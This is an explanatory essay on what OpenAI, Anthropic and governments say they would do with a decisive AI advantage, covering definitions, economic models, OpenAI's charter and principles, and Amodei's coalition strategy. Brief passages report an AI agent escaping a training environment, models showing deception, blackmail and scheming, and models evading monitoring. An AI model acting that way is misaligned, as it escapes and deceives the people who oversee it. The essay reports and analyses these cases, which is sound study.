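# What governments and AI companies say they would do with a decisive AI advantage

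## What a decisive AI advantage is and how to read a promise about it

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in artificial intelligence so large that its holder could get its way against all rivals combined. Nobody has such a lead, and experts disagree about whether anyone could get one. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some also want to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. These companies, and the governments that might direct or restrain them, have said publicly what they would do with such systems. How far their statements can be relied on depends partly on what the holder of a decisive lead would be free to do.

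The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) described a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. Either a democratic world republic or a dictatorship would fit this description. Bostrom thought a breakthrough in AI could create a singleton, because an agency with a decisive lead could stop everyone else from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called this lead a "decisive strategic advantage" and defined it as superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025).

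*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds duration to the definition. The holder can secure the outcomes it prefers by every lever of power, and can keep that position indefinitely. The early Cold War shows why duration matters. For a few years, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. The blogger pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several American hawks urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. No president ordered one, and the United States lost its monopoly.

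That episode also shows the difference between the ability to dominate and the will to do so. Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage requires only the ability, whereas pimpale would call an advantage decisive only if its holder could plausibly bring itself to use it. Bostrom's definition is better for studying promises, because a promise is a statement about will. If the definition required the will to dominate, a holder that sincerely promised restraint would not count as having a decisive advantage.

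### How it differs from an ordinary lead

A company with the best-selling product has a lead of the ordinary sort, and so does an army with the best drones. Rivals can copy it, ally against it or wait for it to pass. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the research organisation RAND, works out when waiting stops helping. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. Let Δx be the gap between them in the quality of their technology and Δz the gap in how widely they have put AI to work. Where hardware is plentiful, the gaps change over time as follows:

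Δx′ = φ + λ₁Δx + βΔz

Δz′ = ξ + ρΔx + λ₂Δz

The constants φ and ξ raise or lower each gap at a steady rate. Negative values of λ₁ and λ₂ shrink the gaps, as happens when a follower copies the leader. But β measures how much experience from deployment improves technology, and ρ measures how much better technology widens deployment. If βρ is larger than λ₁λ₂, this feedback outweighs the copying and both gaps keep growing, although neither gap would do so on its own.

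Sytsma ran the full model on thousands of combinations of parameter values. In some, the early lead faded; in others, even a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further, was sufficient but not necessary for dominance. The model assumes that AI can completely replace human labour and that its owner can deploy it reliably, so the results are possibilities rather than forecasts. Sytsma also distinguishes the capacity for dominance from the political intent to exercise it.

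Forethought, a research group, asks whether one country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger one keeps the same proportional lead. If the growth rate instead rises with the size of the economy, the larger one pulls further ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, could outgrow it. A leader would therefore need more than half of world output. Forethought finds that plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar increase would take the United States to about 70 percent. A more serious obstacle is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, coordinated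 effort to keep its technology from spreading.

Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to gaining a decisive advantage by military means. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even technologically powerful states can impose on weaker ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) distinguishes weapons that bring sweeping advantages, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a state's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly" that would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy. Only the monopoly is decisive in Bostrom's sense. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that to provide such an advantage, superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

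AI might give a country a decisive advantage by helping it find the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which depend on staying hidden. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that a decade brings a century of progress. Against such worries, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that very advanced AI might be decisive against a rival with today's systems but not against one only slightly behind.

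Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite view in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He claimed that a lead of mere months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Most of the disagreement is about whether that condition holds. A few months would separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superior ones if AI can improve AI fast enough, but would otherwise be an ordinary lead.

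### Who might come to hold one

Few parties could plausibly come to control AI far ahead of everyone else's. The most obvious candidates are the leading American companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Whoever runs the first successful project would start with a great deal of discretion because, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out, the project would by default have ultimate control over how its systems behave. The US government regulates these companies and buys from them. Patell and Guest mention military awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and think the government and companies may become more closely tied. In China the candidate is the state together with its companies. Alibaba's chief executive says the company has made AGI its primary objective. Rendall and colleagues judge that, as of October 2026, China does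 not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

A rival government may care less about the line between a company and its government than they do. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the firm's ability as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. The Chinese government can therefore interpret an American company's promise as a statement about what the United States would do, whatever the company meant.

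Two developments have made all this a practical question. AI coding agents now play such a large part in building AI that the early stages of the self-reinforcing cycle may already be visible, Rendall and colleagues argue. Companies also keep some of their strongest models from general use. Politicians have begun to talk as if the outcome will be final, and President Trump declared in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but they observe that fear of one could be enough to tempt a rival into preventive war. Statements of intent therefore matter to such a rival even if a decisive advantage turns out to be impossible.

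### Access, proceeds and decision rights

Most would-be controllers promise to share something, which could be access, proceeds or decision rights. Access is permission to use an AI system, which its owner can normally withdraw. Proceeds are the money and goods that AI produces. Decision rights give others a say in how AI is built, used and limited, and the owner cannot simply ignore it.

If all of a country's citizens can use a foreign chatbot, that access may be worth a great deal to them, but it gives them no claim on the profits, which belong to the company's owners. Microsoft, for example, holds 27 percent of OpenAI's stock (Fortune, 2026), while using ChatGPT entitles nobody to a share. The citizens also have no vote on what the chatbot will refuse to do, what it will cost next year, or whether it will stay available in their country. Using it more would not change this, and would make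 losing it more painful.

These distinctions follow, with one change, *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), which found that people who call for "democratising" AI may mean its use, development, profits or governance, and that these goals sometimes conflict. Use corresponds to access, profits to proceeds and governance to decision rights, but development fits less neatly. A country that can download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can build on it without permission, and the developer can no longer take that access back. The country still has no say over the next model. Seger and colleagues warn against confusing democratisation with wider accessibility, though *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that people in AI often use the word in that sense. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), one purpose of sharing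 profits is to prevent a wider economic divide between nations that lead in AI and nations that lag.

Economists who study land and fisheries make a similar distinction. In the typology that Sterner and Coria recommend, property is a bundle of rights to enter and enjoy a resource, to use it for profit, to set the rules for its use, to exclude others, and to sell. In *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, Schlager and Ostrom (1992) rank holders by how many of these rights they have, from "authorized user" up to "owner". The chatbot's users are near the bottom of that ranking.

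At least one company accepts the distinction. OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 principles that "in addition to giving everyone access to AI" the world must ensure that democratic processes, not AI laboratories alone, settle key decisions. A reader can fairly judge later offers of access by that standard.

### What to ask of a statement

The statements come in several forms. A charter states an organisation's purposes. An essay gives its authors' reasoning. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI argued that a broad distribution of power will help lead to a better future, a belief that does not by itself commit the company to giving anyone anything. A strategy sets out a government's aims, as in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. Regulations, including the export controls that limit sales of AI chips abroad, bind people and firms within a government's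 reach. Treaties bind the states that join them, and contracts bind their parties.

Such different documents can be compared by asking who is to benefit, what the holder would share, on what conditions, and who could enforce the promise. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to use any influence it obtains over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all". The beneficiary is humanity, but what humanity would receive is less clear, since "benefit" could mean access, proceeds, or just living in a world that AI has improved. The commitment applies only to whatever influence OpenAI turns out to have, and the Charter gives no one outside OpenAI the power to enforce it. The Action Plan has a narrower beneficiary. Its opening presents victory in the AI race as the start of a new era of prosperity and security "for the American people", and does not say what other countries might receive. Enforcement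 matters especially because a party that gains a decisive advantage may then have both the motive and the power to break its word.

Few of these texts mention a decisive advantage. Most refer to leadership, AGI or superintelligence, none of which is the same thing. A company could build AGI as OpenAI defines it, for example, and a competitor could do the same within a year. Even "dominance" is ambiguous. In the preamble to the Action Plan, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which could describe a position from which the United States might dictate to everyone else. But the introduction, in the excerpt annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025) by the think tank CNAS, describes a very strong but ordinary lead: whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits.

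According to pimpale, a decisive advantage is often an unnamed background assumption in AI policy. That may well be true of the people who wrote some of these documents, but reading a text about leadership as a plan for power over all rivals combined is still an inference and should be labeled as one. Some authors come closer to the subject. Pruet and colleagues list "the possibility of decisive advantage" among the reasons unanswered technical questions matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies may be able to turn their superiority in AI into "a durable advantage", a phrase that leaves open how long the advantage would last and whether it would hold against all rivals at once.

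## OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that promised to benefit all of humanity. It has restated that promise many times since, in a charter, tax filings, essays and proposals to its competitors. Humanity has always been the beneficiary, but OpenAI has changed much of what it promises to do.

### The 2018 Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter begins with the mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI wrote that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this, so in principle it does not need to build AGI first. But it also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter therefore gives OpenAI a reason to seek the lead as well as rules for using it.

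The first rule is to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". A company with a decisive advantage would influence nearly everything people did with the technology. Before each sale, including a sale to its own government, it would have to ask whether the buyer would gain too much power. It would have to ask the same about itself, since a company that can overrule all its rivals is a concentration of power. But because the rule only covers power that is "unduly" concentrated, the company could reason that its own power was justified by being more careful than anyone else.

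A company can also give its influence to a government. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War on 28 February 2026, after Anthropic had refused to give the government unfettered military access to its AI. According to a partial transcript quoted by Techdirt, Altman told employees days later that they might approve of one military operation and object to another, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that." If the government makes the operational decisions, OpenAI has less influence over deployment, so its promise about "any influence we obtain" covers less. OpenAI could then keep the promise while a government used its systems to dominate others.

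The next commitment, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," sounds stronger. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests before its own. Taken literally, the duty would oblige a winner to reject the most profitable use of AGI whenever another use served humanity better. OpenAI also promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. But a trustee for everyone would need a way to choose between people who disagree about what is good for them, and the Charter doesn't provide one.

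OpenAI's most specific promise is to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI itself would judge whether the project was close enough, was careful enough and had the right values.

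OpenAI's own estimates imply that such judgements are due now. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, Altman told TIME in August 2026 that he expected the company to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, a strong rival could hardly be much more than two years from AGI. But the clause applies only if the rival would get there first, so OpenAI doesn't have to act on it as long as it expects to win.

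If every laboratory had made the same pledge as OpenAI and kept it, the leader would receive help from its former competitors and could slow down to work on safety without fear of being overtaken. It would also have no independent rival left to restrain it. The clause therefore reduces the danger of a race but concentrates power further, which OpenAI warns against in its first commitment.

Much smaller acts of assistance have proved difficult. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies came close to an agreement to test each other's models, but the deal fell through at the contract stage. Antitrust law is another obstacle. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. Their complaint relies on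 public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) explains that the alleged victims are paying subscribers. A promise to stop competing altogether would seem to invite the same complaint.

### The principles of April 2026

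On 26 April 2026 Altman published "Our principles", which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under democratization, OpenAI promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". Altman writes that a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way would be much better than one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Earlier that month Altman had written on a personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". Altman's remedy, in a passage that Desmarais quotes, was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". This comes close to saying that nobody, including OpenAI, should hold a decisive advantage.

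Empowerment means giving users wide latitude, with caution at first and fewer constraints as evidence accumulates. Universal prosperity means that everyone can have an excellent life. OpenAI would contribute by making AI cheap and plentiful, for which it says it must build huge amounts of infrastructure. It suggests that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part in the value created. The company therefore offers access to AI but leaves most of the question of how to share the proceeds to governments. Resilience means defending society against threats such as new pathogens that AI might help someone create, and OpenAI promises to make significant use of its Foundation's resources for this work.

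Altman kept the mission, the opposition to concentrated power and the commitment to safety research, but left out the fiduciary duty to humanity, the promise about conflicts of interest and the pledge to stop and assist. The closest he comes to that pledge is saying that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This goes further than the old pledge in one respect, because it could apply when OpenAI is ahead. But it is only a prediction, and it doesn't specify when OpenAI would have to act or oblige it to help a rival.

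The fifth principle, adaptability, qualifies the other four. OpenAI can imagine periods in which it will "have to trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Presumably it would then restrict what people could do with its systems until society was better prepared. That is reasonable if a model could help someone start a pandemic. However, a company with a decisive advantage would probably have AI far beyond anything society had prepared for, so its argument for withholding access would be strongest when everyone else most needed access.

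In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, followed the principles with a plan called "Built for broad benefit". It set a goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" and said a few institutions must not control "most of the capability and most of the upside". The plan is more guarded about proceeds, saying everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" but not guaranteeing one. It goes further than the April text on decision rights, calling for an international organisation that could, among other things, make it possible for the world to slow frontier development. But OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher, and believes AI may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. If it succeeds, this could start the self-reinforcing progress that might give one company a decisive lead.

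OpenAI has apparently neither withdrawn the Charter nor said how it fits with Altman's April text, which does not mention it. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, with its opening statement that it "describes the principles we use". But *Our approach to public policy*, also on the website, presents the newer principles as the ones that "guide how we build AI and engage in public policy". Much of the press treated the April text as the Charter's successor. Desmarais reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described Altman as rewriting the company's principles. The commitments that appear in both texts seem secure, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it still considers itself bound by the pledge to stop and assist.

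### The mission statement in the tax filings

American charities must describe their mission in an annual tax return. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. In its 2016 return, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the good of all humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to help the world build safe AI, to make the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and to share its plans and capabilities openly.

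OpenAI dropped the promise of openness in 2018. In 2021 it stopped saying it would help the world build safe AI and said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself. A year later it added the word "safely", making its mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The return for 2024 replaced nearly everything with one sentence: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

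*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the removal of the word "safely" to the company's restructuring, which gave investors a larger role. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University and was the first to notice the change, fears that OpenAI's boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when their mission does not mention it. OpenAI responded that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

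That answer has some merit. The new sentence is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 Charter, where a commitment to build "safe and beneficial AGI" comes directly after it. "Safely" had been in the tax filings only since 2022, although earlier versions did mention safe AI. And a company with outside shareholders could no longer honestly call itself unconstrained by the need for a financial return. But OpenAI also removed the words about wide and even distribution, and that change may matter more to the question of what a winner would share. The new phrase, "benefits all of humanity", allows for almost all of the gains to go to a few as long as everyone benefits somewhat, which "evenly" ruled out.

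### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, they write that even perfectly aligned AI, which reliably pursues what people intend, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

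The idea has a precedent. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had wanted the public to set the limits of such systems democratically, as The Decoder reported. The new element is a proposed yardstick, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the i-th word (strictly, a word fragment) of a text the probability pᵢ, then over N words:

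loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Pachocki had suggested the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's own figures.

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not specify where the threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve would still restrain someone.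 But it is hard to know how much it would restrain them as long as nobody outside the companies decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

The proposal compares AI with people, but its threshold would also affect whether one laboratory could gain a decisive advantage, which is a lead over rivals. If every laboratory had to stop at the same threshold, the leader would wait there while the others caught up, and nobody could pull far ahead just by building a smarter model. If one laboratory ignored the threshold, its rivals' restraint would help it pull ahead, so the lack of an inspector matters.

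Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss measures only the results of the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It doesn't measure the results of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

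Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A cap might also push companies to invest more in reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

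An estimate in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests how much the first drawback matters. Among open-weight models that reason before answering, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as ability at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is far from sure that it would hold, particularly once companies under a cap put all their effort into the other methods. A cap on perplexity alone would thus slow progress without stopping it, and a company could still build a large lead while complying.

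### A policy or a duty

The best evidence for OpenAI's sincerity is that it has made sacrifices that a company concerned only with winning would have had little reason to make. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. Pachocki also gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position by publishing the perplexity figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), who often criticises the company, thanked it for making a real sacrifice, which the evaluation group METR had confirmed. According to *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki has also said that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, though it cannot solve the problem alone.

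OpenAI's defenders can add that a promise about an unknown technology should be revisable. If OpenAI had been held to its 2016 aim of openly sharing its capabilities, it might now have to hand dangerous systems to anyone who asked. The Charter already warned that safety and security concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing. Not every revision makes the texts vaguer, either. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by Fortune (2026), found OpenAI's policy proposals of April 2026 "a real improvement" on earlier, more "floaty" documents, and liked the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. Calvin also pointed out that OpenAI executives were leading lobbying efforts through Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours industry-friendly rules.

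The objection is that OpenAI's principles are a policy rather than a duty, because OpenAI can revise them and humanity, the supposed beneficiary, has no part in the decision. A trustee cannot simply rewrite a trust after coming to believe that the beneficiaries would be better off with less. The sacrifices OpenAI made in 2026 do not resolve this, because it had strong competitors at the time, and a company with a decisive advantage would have none.

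OpenAI's reply is in the April principles, where it promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". This promise offers some protection today, because customers can leave, employees can resign and governments can legislate if they dislike an explanation. It would offer much less once OpenAI could get its way against all of them. In the same document, Altman left out the Charter's pledge to stop and assist, and gave no reason. He had nothing to explain if the Charter still stands, but if it doesn't, OpenAI dropped its most specific commitment without the explanation it was promising.

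## Anthropic and the case for a coalition of democracies

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a rival company with its own public mission. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a coalition of democracies to lead in AI and offer the benefits to other countries on certain conditions, whereas OpenAI promises benefits to humanity without political conditions. Amodei has made this case in non-binding essays on his personal website, although Anthropic released policy proposals alongside the most recent one.

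### The entente strategy

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that "powerful AI" could do. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running as millions of copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected it to improve health and reduce poverty, but saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace. If anything, he thought it would help dictators by improving surveillance and propaganda. He concluded that democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. His "current guess" at how they could get it was an "entente strategy", the title of a then-forthcoming RAND paper with roughly the same plan.

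The coalition would start by securing its supply chain, scaling up its AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment that makes them. Outsiders would receive nothing at this stage. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that members should share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and work together to deny both to adversaries.

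The coalition would then use its AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. In the June version, members would help defend one another with AI-driven cyberdefences, drones and shared intelligence. In return, each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties.

The carrot is an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with "a wider and wider group of countries" if they support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more states accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the same bargain. They would stop competing with the democracies, and in return they would receive all the benefits and avoid having to "fight a superior foe". Amodei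 hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

He would have democracies reach the citizens of hostile governments without those governments' consent, by providing information and AI services that autocracies lacked the technical ability to block. A dissident might then carry an AI more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia. This access would come without political conditions, but a government that lost control of its information this way would be unlikely to welcome it.

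Members with enough chips could train their own AI instead of relying only on access to somebody else's. They would also coordinate safety rules, which would give them some decision rights, and each would keep "full authority over its own affairs". But Amodei does not include model weights among the things members would share, or give members a vote on what the leading American companies build. Anthropic also cannot guarantee access to its models. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the day after Amodei published the June essay, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models.

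The terms for poor countries are less clear. In 2024 Amodei wrote that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He thought perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" was economic growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world. At that rate, output per person in sub-Saharan Africa, about $2,000 at the time, would grow sixfold in a decade. He attached no political condition to any of this, but a few pages later he made the benefits of AI the coalition's main bargaining tool. The two passages leave open whether a poor dictatorship that refused the bargain would still get new medicines.

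By June 2026 Amodei had softened the plan in some respects. He no longer listed quick scaling among the coalition's goals, and he wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Countries that were "less naturally aligned" could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. But he still wanted to make the disadvantages of staying outside clear. He wrote that a nation with powerful AI facing one that was three years behind could be like Marines from the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen.

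### Limits on democracies and on AI companies

The 2024 essay covered how democracies could win in much more detail than what they might do afterwards. Amodei took up the latter in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dates to 26 January 2026. He ranked the parties that might use AI to seize power in order of severity. He put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of undemocratic countries that merely host large datacentres and, last, AI companies.

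Repression normally takes many people, some of whom will refuse to take part. Amodei worries that democratic governments could get around this safeguard with AI tools, which need few operators, and he observed that some democracies' safeguards were already eroding. He would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

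He applied this rule to four uses of AI. He called mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate". He thought fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate uses in defending democracies, so he asked for extreme care and oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. He mainly feared that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. In June he proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and suggested that a court or legal panel might hold an "off switch" for such weapons generally.

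He thinks existing law would not be enough. The US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. In the past, nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could use them to map the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment.

Amodei admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to call AI companies a danger. They control datacentres, know best how to use their models, and may influence hundreds of millions of users, whom they could in principle "brainwash". They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but he doubted that ordinary corporate governance could restrain them. He suggested that companies might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power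 without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda. In June he added that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and mentioned Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

This is more candid than OpenAI's Charter, which warns against undue concentrations of power without naming OpenAI as a possible one. But Amodei said only that the promises "may" have value, and he did not make them on Anthropic's behalf in that passage.

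### Tegmark's objection

All of these plans assume that whoever builds powerful AI will be able to control it. Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, rejected that assumption in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei's first essay. Tegmark argued that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race" rather than an ordinary arms race, because the winner would lose control of what it had built and both sides would lose massively. On this view, the coalition would have no advantage to use or share even if it won.

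The argument depends on AGI arriving before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark pointed out that forecasts of AGI had shortened from decades to years, while no solution to the control problem was in sight. Much of what companies called alignment trained models not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. The first AGI would probably combine language models with memory, software tools and other systems, and research on controlling such hybrids was primitive. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that any company claiming to have a secret plan was lying, because it would share a real one so that its competitors could control their AGI if they won the race.

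Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Each country would adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could offer a quantitative safety guarantee, like the limit of 0.0001 percent a year that he gave for the risk of a nuclear reactor meltdown. Once the United States and China had such standards, they could jointly press other countries to follow. Tegmark expected this to make both countries far wealthier than dominance could. It would still mean two powers "strong-arming the rest of the world", as he put it, so not everyone would have a say.

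A little arithmetic shows where he and Amodei part. Suppose that losing control of AI and living under a permanent dictatorship are equally bad. If the democracies race, they may win and lose control of their AI, with probability c, or a dictatorship may beat them anyway, with probability s. If they hold back, a rival may build AGI regardless, with probability r, and either entrench itself or lose control. Racing is the better gamble only if

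c + s < r

Tegmark puts c close to one, and thinks r can be small because China doesn't want to lose control any more than anyone else does. Amodei believes c is much lower and r is high. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suspected that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted, and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent. Amodei may not hold these estimates, but anyone who did would have a reason to race.

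Amodei replies in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He says they picture AI relentlessly pursuing a single goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. He considers misalignment a real risk, but not inevitable, or even probable from first principles. A defender of the entente could add that denying chips to China would lengthen the democracies' lead and give them more time to work on safety.

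Tegmark has the stronger argument about control so far. Amodei himself lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours that researchers have seen in AI models, and calls training "more an art than a science". OpenAI's pause in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, also supports Tegmark's view. But his claim that nobody can win requires loss of control to be nearly certain, and this evidence doesn't show that it is. He is also optimistic about China. A government that believed it could control AGI would have no selfish reason to wait, even if it was wrong.

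### Rivals who strike first and democracies that change

A lead could also start a war before anyone had a chance to use it. Patell and Guest worry that fear of a decisive advantage might tempt a rival into preventive war, and this applies strongly to the entente because Amodei has published the plan. A Chinese leader who took it seriously would expect to face a superior coalition within a few years and have to accept its terms. That leader might prefer to fight or sabotage datacentres while the two sides were still nearly equal. Waiting for the lead to pass would be dangerous, because Amodei hopes to turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

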